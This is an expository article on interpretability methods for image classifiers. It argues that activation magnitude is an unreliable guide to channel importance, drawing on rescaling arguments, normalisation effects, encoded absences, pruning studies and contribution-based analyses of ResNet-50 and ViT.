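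Strong activations also tend to fall on meaningful parts of an image. Gorton cites backgrounds as an example of positions with small activations. Zagoruyko and Komodakis inspected maps from several networks and found that early layers responded most to fine local detail, middle layers to distinctive parts such as eyes and wheels, and late layers to whole objects. More accurate networks had peaks where weaker networks had none. They report no measurements of this pattern, but they did measure whether the maps helped a student network. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 for a 16-layer student whose teacher had the same depth but twice as many channels.

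| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Student with labels only | 8.77% |
| Student matching the teacher's full activations | 8.51% |
| Student matching the teacher's maps | 7.93% |
| Teacher | 6.31% |

The maps beat the full activations for all four pairs of teacher and student. On ImageNet, maps from ResNet-34 lowered ResNet-18's error from 30.4% to 29.3%. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, a small student had an error of 13.5% without a teacher, 12.1% when it matched the teacher's gradients at the pixels, and 11.2% when it matched activation maps. The comparison between gradients and activation maps is weak because the activation version required a different teacher and each figure comes from a single run.

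These results show that the locations of strong activations are useful for training a student, but not that those activations produced the teacher's answer. A map that only outlined the object could also help a student learn which parts of the image to use, and Zagoruyko and Komodakis did not test how the teacher performed without the highlighted units.

### The scale of a channel is arbitrary

The most basic objection is that one can change the size of a channel's activations without changing anything the network does. Take a channel with incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$, and multiply both by a positive number $s$. At every position, the new activation is

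$$\max(0,\;s\,w\cdot x+s\,b)=s\,\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)=sA$$

Now divide each of the channel's outgoing weights $u$ by $s$. The channel's input to the next layer is

$$\frac{u}{s}\times sA=uA$$

which is what it was before. Every later activation and every logit therefore stays the same for every possible image. Max pooling and average pooling do not affect the argument, because multiplying their inputs by $s$ multiplies their outputs by $s$. The number must be positive because a negative one would change which inputs pass the ReLU.

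With $s=100$, a minor channel could rise to the top of a ranking by activation in a network that answers exactly as before. Other scores respond differently:

| Score | Effect of the rescaling |
|---|---|
| Activation | Multiplied by $s$ |
| Gradient and internal influence | Divided by $s$ |
| Activation times gradient | Unchanged |
| Conductance | Unchanged |
| Effect of setting the channel to zero | Unchanged |

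The gradient shrinks because a unit increase in the new activation corresponds to only $1/s$ of a unit in the old one. The factors $s$ and $1/s$ cancel in activation times gradient, and also in conductance, which multiplies gradients by changes in activation.

Maps based on the norm of the activations at each position also depend on how the channels are scaled. Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations of 3 and 4 at the left position and 6 and 0 at the right. The norms are 5 and 6, so the right position looks stronger. Multiplying the second channel by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the left norm to about 40 and leaves the right norm at 6. The left position now looks stronger, although the network's output is identical. Zagoruyko and Komodakis scaled each whole map to length 1 before comparing teacher and student, which removes differences in overall size but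 not the effect of differences in scale between channels.

One reply is that training does not choose scales at random. Many networks train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. If a channel's incoming weights have norm $I$ and its outgoing weights have norm $O$, the rescaled channel incurs a penalty proportional to

$$s^2I^2+\frac{O^2}{s^2}$$

Among the rescalings of a channel's weights that leave the network's output unchanged, the weight decay penalty is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. Weight decay thus encourages channels with strong outgoing weights to have strong incoming weights too, which gives the size of an activation some meaning. But the outgoing norm combines the channel's effects on every detector in the next layer, so it does not show how much the channel matters to one class.

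#### Where normalisation breaks the argument

Batch normalisation does not remove this freedom, because it treats each channel separately. One can multiply the channel's learned scale and shift by $s$ instead of changing the filter. In ResNet-50, shortcut connections let several blocks add to the same channel, so one has to apply the change to every filter that feeds the channel and the reverse change to every filter that uses it.

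The argument fails when normalisation combines several channels. For example, if a step divides each activation vector by its norm, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the second channel by 10 before this step changes the result to about (0.07, 1.00). Dividing the second channel's outgoing weights by 10 does not undo this change, because the first channel has shrunk too. The relative sizes of the channels therefore affect what the network computes in such a layer.

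Layer normalisation, which is standard in vision transformers, has this effect. So does local response normalisation, which divides an activation by a quantity that depends on the squared activations of neighbouring channels. InceptionV1 uses local response normalisation only before its nine modules, so the proof applies within and between the modules. Gorton found that small errors in copying this step to another software library significantly changed the model's behaviour.

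### Activation hides the sign of an effect

An activation after a ReLU is never negative, but it can still lower a logit, even with a fixed scale. If the edge channel in the earlier 2 by 2 example had a negative class weight, it would lower the "Labrador retriever" logit but still rank first by activation.

Dhamdhere and colleagues measured how much filters' effects oppose each other in their convolutional network for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. For each of 100 inputs, they removed the filters one at a time, then divided the absolute value of the summed effects on the score by the sum of the effects' absolute values. This ratio would be 1 if every filter pushed the score in the same direction, but for most inputs it was far below 1. Nearly all the filters supported only one sentiment, positive or negative, across thousands of examples. A filter with a large activation could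 therefore be the strongest evidence against the network's answer.

Taking the absolute value of the activations, as the attention maps do, does not help. Activations after a ReLU are already nonnegative, and the sign that matters is that of the gradient.

### Features that matter by being absent

A feature can also affect an answer when its activation is zero. Suppose that a detector for Irish setters computes

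$$z=\max(0,\;t-p)$$

where $t$ measures the presence of setter features and $p$ the presence of spaniel features. In a photograph of a setter with $t=5$ and $p=0$, the output is 5. If the dog also had a spaniel's snout, so that $p=4$, the output would be 1. The absence of spaniel features helps the detector respond, although the spaniel channel is silent.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept in an image if adding the concept would lower the unit's activation. To do this, a unit needs only a negative weight from the concept and some other source of positive input, such as the setter features here.

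Activation times gradient also assigns zero to the silent spaniel channel, because it uses the common baseline of zero, which treats the absence of every feature as normal. If the baseline is instead a typical dog photograph in which $p=2$, the change in activation is −2 and the gradient is −1, so the absence contributes +2.

Hesse and colleagues proposed two ways to find encoded absences. One computes the contributions to a class on photographs of other classes, where the missing concept may be present and receive negative credit. The other searches for image patches that minimize a channel's value before the ReLU. In a small test, they trained a network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. For an image without a green pixel, integrated gradients credited the red and blue pixels, whose number did not distinguish the classes. For an image with a green pixel, attributing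 the score for "no green pixel" gave that pixel negative credit.

They then tested networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a patch 48 pixels wide into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation.

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
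| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In ResNet-50, pasting in the least activating patches removed 83% of the average activation, compared with 11% for random patches. Some drop was likely, since the researchers chose these patches for their low activations, but the comparison shows that the suppression carries over to other photographs and that pasting alone does not explain it. The effect was much smaller in the transformer.

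An older method describes channels with logical formulas that can include "not". Patches labelled by this method had no more effect than random patches. The method identifies concepts that do not overlap with a channel's activations, but such concepts do not necessarily suppress the channel.

The examples suggest that absences help separate similar classes. One channel in ResNet-50 responded to features of border collies and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues show three such channels and say the pattern recurred, but they did not measure how much these absences contribute to classification.

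In a second experiment, Hesse and colleagues tested the effect on a network's answers. They trained networks to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, using photographs in which a colourful patch appeared with every benign lesion and with no malignant one. They trained some of the networks with an extra penalty on the patch's contributions. They then tested the networks on photographs without patches and on photographs with the association reversed.

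| Contributions penalised during training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with the association reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 2% |
| To "benign" | 77% | 41% |
| To "benign" and "malignant" | 81% | 59% |

With only the first penalty, the network recognised 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them. It relied less on the patch as evidence for "benign", but still treated the patch's absence as evidence for "malignant". Adding the second penalty raised the figure to 43%, but the same network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, so some of the bias remained. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the second penalty removed the bias, because accuracy on photographs without patches matched that of a network trained on unbiased photographs.

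### Four scores compared with ablation

Activation did badly in the InceptionV1 test by Dhamdhere and colleagues, which correlated each score with the effect of removing single channels. They ran the same comparison on their text classifier:

| Score | Correlation in InceptionV1 | Correlation in the text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
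| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A short formula shows why this test favours activation times gradient. If a unit has activation $a$ and everything else in its layer stays fixed, the effect of setting it to zero is

$$y(a)-y(0)=a\times(\text{average gradient between }0\text{ and }a)$$

Activation times gradient uses the gradient at $a$ in place of the average, so the two agree whenever the gradient changes little over that range. Conductance tracks all the activations as the whole image brightens from black. Its lower correlation (0.79 against 0.92) may partly reflect that it measures something different, so the gap does not establish which score is better.

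The test may also understate how well activation predicts importance. The ten channels with the highest scores could come from any of the nine modules, whose scales may not be comparable. All ten also had large activations, which can make the correlation weaker than it would be over all channels. A correlation of 0.07 therefore shows that activation is a poor guide to which of the most active channels matters most, but not that inactive channels matter just as much.

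The feature-selection test avoids the built-in similarity to ablation. Over the four sets of five classes, classifiers trained on the 20 channels with the highest internal influence were right 73% of the time, which places that score between activation and activation times gradient. Results for two of the sets show how much the task mattered:

| Method for choosing channels | Water vessels, 5 channels | Water vessels, 20 channels | Random classes, 5 channels | Random classes, 20 channels |
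|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 38% | 55% | 55% | 69% |
| Internal influence | 45% | 68% | 50% | 75% |
| Activation times gradient | 33% | 70% | 68% | 88% |
| Conductance | 49% | 79% | 88% | 94% |

Choosing channels by activation gave accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing in every case. With only five channels, it even did better than activation times gradient on water vessels, though only by a few photographs. Strongly active channels evidently carry information about a class. But the test trains a new classifier on them, so it cannot show that InceptionV1 itself uses that information.

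### What early pruning research found

Researchers had compared activations with measured effects two years earlier, for a practical reason. Pruning makes a network smaller and faster by removing the channels it can best do without, and measuring the effect of every removal is slow. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, therefore looked for a cheap substitute. One candidate was mean activation, on the reasoning that a detector with small activations is probably unimportant to the task. Another was activation times gradient, with the training loss in place of a logit:

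$$\Theta_c=\Big|\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}A_{c,i,j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{c,i,j}}\Big|$$

They averaged this score over images. As a reference, they removed each channel separately and recorded the absolute change in the loss $L$. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and this change, calculated within layers and then averaged. The first four rows are for networks trained on ImageNet and then retrained on a smaller set of flower or bird images.

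| Network and images | Size of weights | Mean activation | How often active | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.58 |

Mean activation was a moderately good guide to importance in the retrained networks and almost useless on ImageNet. This may be because a network retrained on flowers keeps channels it learned for vehicles or furniture. These would seldom respond to flowers, so a low activation would correctly mark them as unnecessary. A network still doing its original task should have fewer idle channels. Molchanov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

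In VGG-16 retrained on bird images, activation and activation times gradient each had a correlation of 0.77 with the reference measure of importance in the last convolutional layer. In the first layer, the correlation was 0.65 for activation and 0.95 for activation times gradient. The reference measure treats helpful and harmful channels alike, so this comparison doesn't penalize activation for failing to distinguish them. Activation would probably do worse if the aim were to tell evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

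A follow-up dealt with networks that use batch normalisation. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, multiplied each channel by a gate $g$ fixed at 1 and used the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the gate. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g}=\sum_{i,j}A_{c,i,j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{c,i,j}}$$

so this is again activation times gradient, summed over the map. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with measured effects for the first filters of each block was 0.955 when the gate came after batch normalisation and only 0.275 when it came before. The rescaling argument suggests why. During training, batch normalisation divides each channel by its current spread, which cancels any factor applied beforehand. The gradient of a gate placed there is close to zero for the batch as a whole,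 even if removing the channel would do great harm.

With the gate after batch normalisation, the correlation over all the tested layers was above 0.93 in three ImageNet networks. The size of a filter's weights correlated much less, at 0.59 in ResNet-101 and 0.30 in DenseNet-201. Molchanov and colleagues concluded that the magnitude of weights and of batch normalisation's scale factors represents importance poorly. Their comparison did not include mean activation. By their account, Mozer had already questioned the link between the size of weights and importance in 1988.

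### Contributions against activations in ResNet-50

The most detailed comparison so far dates from March 2026. Melander and colleagues call their method CODEC, short for contribution decomposition. It starts with each channel's total contribution, $r_c$, to ResNet-50's highest logit. To measure how concentrated these totals were within a layer, they used the Hoyer index:

$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{\sqrt{C}-\sum_c|r_c|\,\big/\sqrt{\sum_c r_c^2}}{\sqrt{C}-1}$$

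The index is 0 if all $C$ channels have totals of the same size and 1 if only one channel has a nonzero total. For four channels with totals of 3, 0, −4 and 0, the index is $(2-7/5)/(2-1)=0.6$.

Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer measured, and became sparser with depth. Many active channels therefore had little net effect on the leading logit. Some of the sparsity in early layers may come from positive and negative contributions canceling within channels.

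The positive and negative totals were closely correlated in early layers and less so in later ones, which suggests that activation is an unreliable guide to importance for different reasons at different depths. A strongly active channel in an early layer may raise the logit at some positions and lower it at others. In a late layer, its effect is more likely to have a single sign, but the activation does not show whether that sign is positive or negative.

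#### Removing channels chosen by each method

Melander and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on contributions, and they call each group of channels that an autoencoder learns a "mode". For comparison, they trained a second set of autoencoders on the activations. Each dictionary had three times as many modes as the layer had channels. The two sets explained 85% and 84% of the variance in their data on average, so a difference in fit does not account for the results below.

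For each class, they found the mode whose strength best tracked whether a photograph belonged to the class. They removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode and measured accuracy on the class and on another class chosen at random. They also tried keeping only those channels. Modes learned from contributions identified the necessary and sufficient channels more reliably than modes learned from activations, and with them, removing fewer channels was enough to stop the network from recognising the class. The effect of removal increased sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks. The method also worked for dogs, a broader category. Removing the channels of the modes linked to dogs in late layers stopped the network from recognising dogs and left other classes largely unaffected.

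A test on the vision transformer ViT-B distinguished what the network represents from what it uses. Melander and colleagues treated each entry of a patch's activation vector as a channel and summed over patches. In the vectors passed between blocks, activation modes tracked the classes more closely than contribution modes did. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels of a class's activation mode impaired recognition of other classes more than of the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that these channels carry information about the class but push the network away from predicting it. Removing channels chosen by their contributions impaired recognition of the intended class more, especially in late layers, though less selectively than in ResNet-50. The transformer results come from a small sample, with six trials per layer that each used ten classes and ten photographs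 per class.

#### What CODEC leaves untested

The removal experiments compare two sets of learned groups, whereas most analysts are choosing between simple rankings of channels by activation and by contribution. Contributions also have an advantage in this test because they are calculated with respect to the logit of the class that the experiment tries to remove. This advantage is the main reason to use them, but it means that the test measures how well a method targets an output, which activation modes were never meant to do.

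The modes include only positive contributions, so the experiments do not show whether removing the channels that oppose a class would strengthen it. Melander and colleagues ran some of the ResNet-50 analyses only on selected blocks. They found similar sparsity with activation times gradient and with integrated gradients. For 50,000 photographs, integrated gradients took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, while a version of activation times gradient took 1.3 hours.

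### When magnitude is a usable first filter

Magnitude works best for comparing a single channel's activations across positions and photographs, because rescaling the channel multiplies them all by the same factor. An analyst can use these comparisons to find where a channel responds and which photographs activate it. Before the last convolutional layer, though, the most active position may not be the most important.

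To compare different channels, one can first subtract each channel's mean over many photographs and divide by its standard deviation, as the Circuits researchers did when they reported curve responses in standard deviations. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation, then

$$\frac{sA-s\mu}{s\sigma}=\frac{A-\mu}{\sigma}$$

so the result does not depend on the channel's scale. It shows how unusual a response is. A rare response may still have no bearing on the class in question, or may count against it.

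Activation magnitude can also reduce the computation needed for ablation. Setting a unit to zero has no effect if it is already zero, so an analyst who ablates units one at a time can skip the silent ones. This shortcut is exact only for zero ablation, since mean ablation would change those units. It is also not exact for units with small but nonzero activations. Measured by activation times gradient, a unit with an activation of 0.1 and a gradient of 5 contributes more than one with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.1. Gradients take little computation, so an analyst can easily check how much total contribution a threshold would discard, and has little reason to rely on activation alone when explaining a particular logit.

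The risk of training a dictionary mostly on strong activations depends on how the analyst uses it. It may describe prominent features well but be poor at explaining answers that depend on faint ones. Measuring its reconstruction error at random positions would reveal part of the problem. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions and checking the network's answers, as Bhusal and colleagues did, would reveal more.

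Activation magnitude is least useful for explaining why a network chose one class over another, because the activations are the same whichever class is being explained. The problem is worst for similar classes. In a photograph of a border collie, the channels for features of a Leonberger may be inactive, and any threshold on activation would discard them. To find out whether their inactivity affected the network's choice, an analyst has to compare the photograph with one that activates those channels, such as a photograph of a Leonberger.
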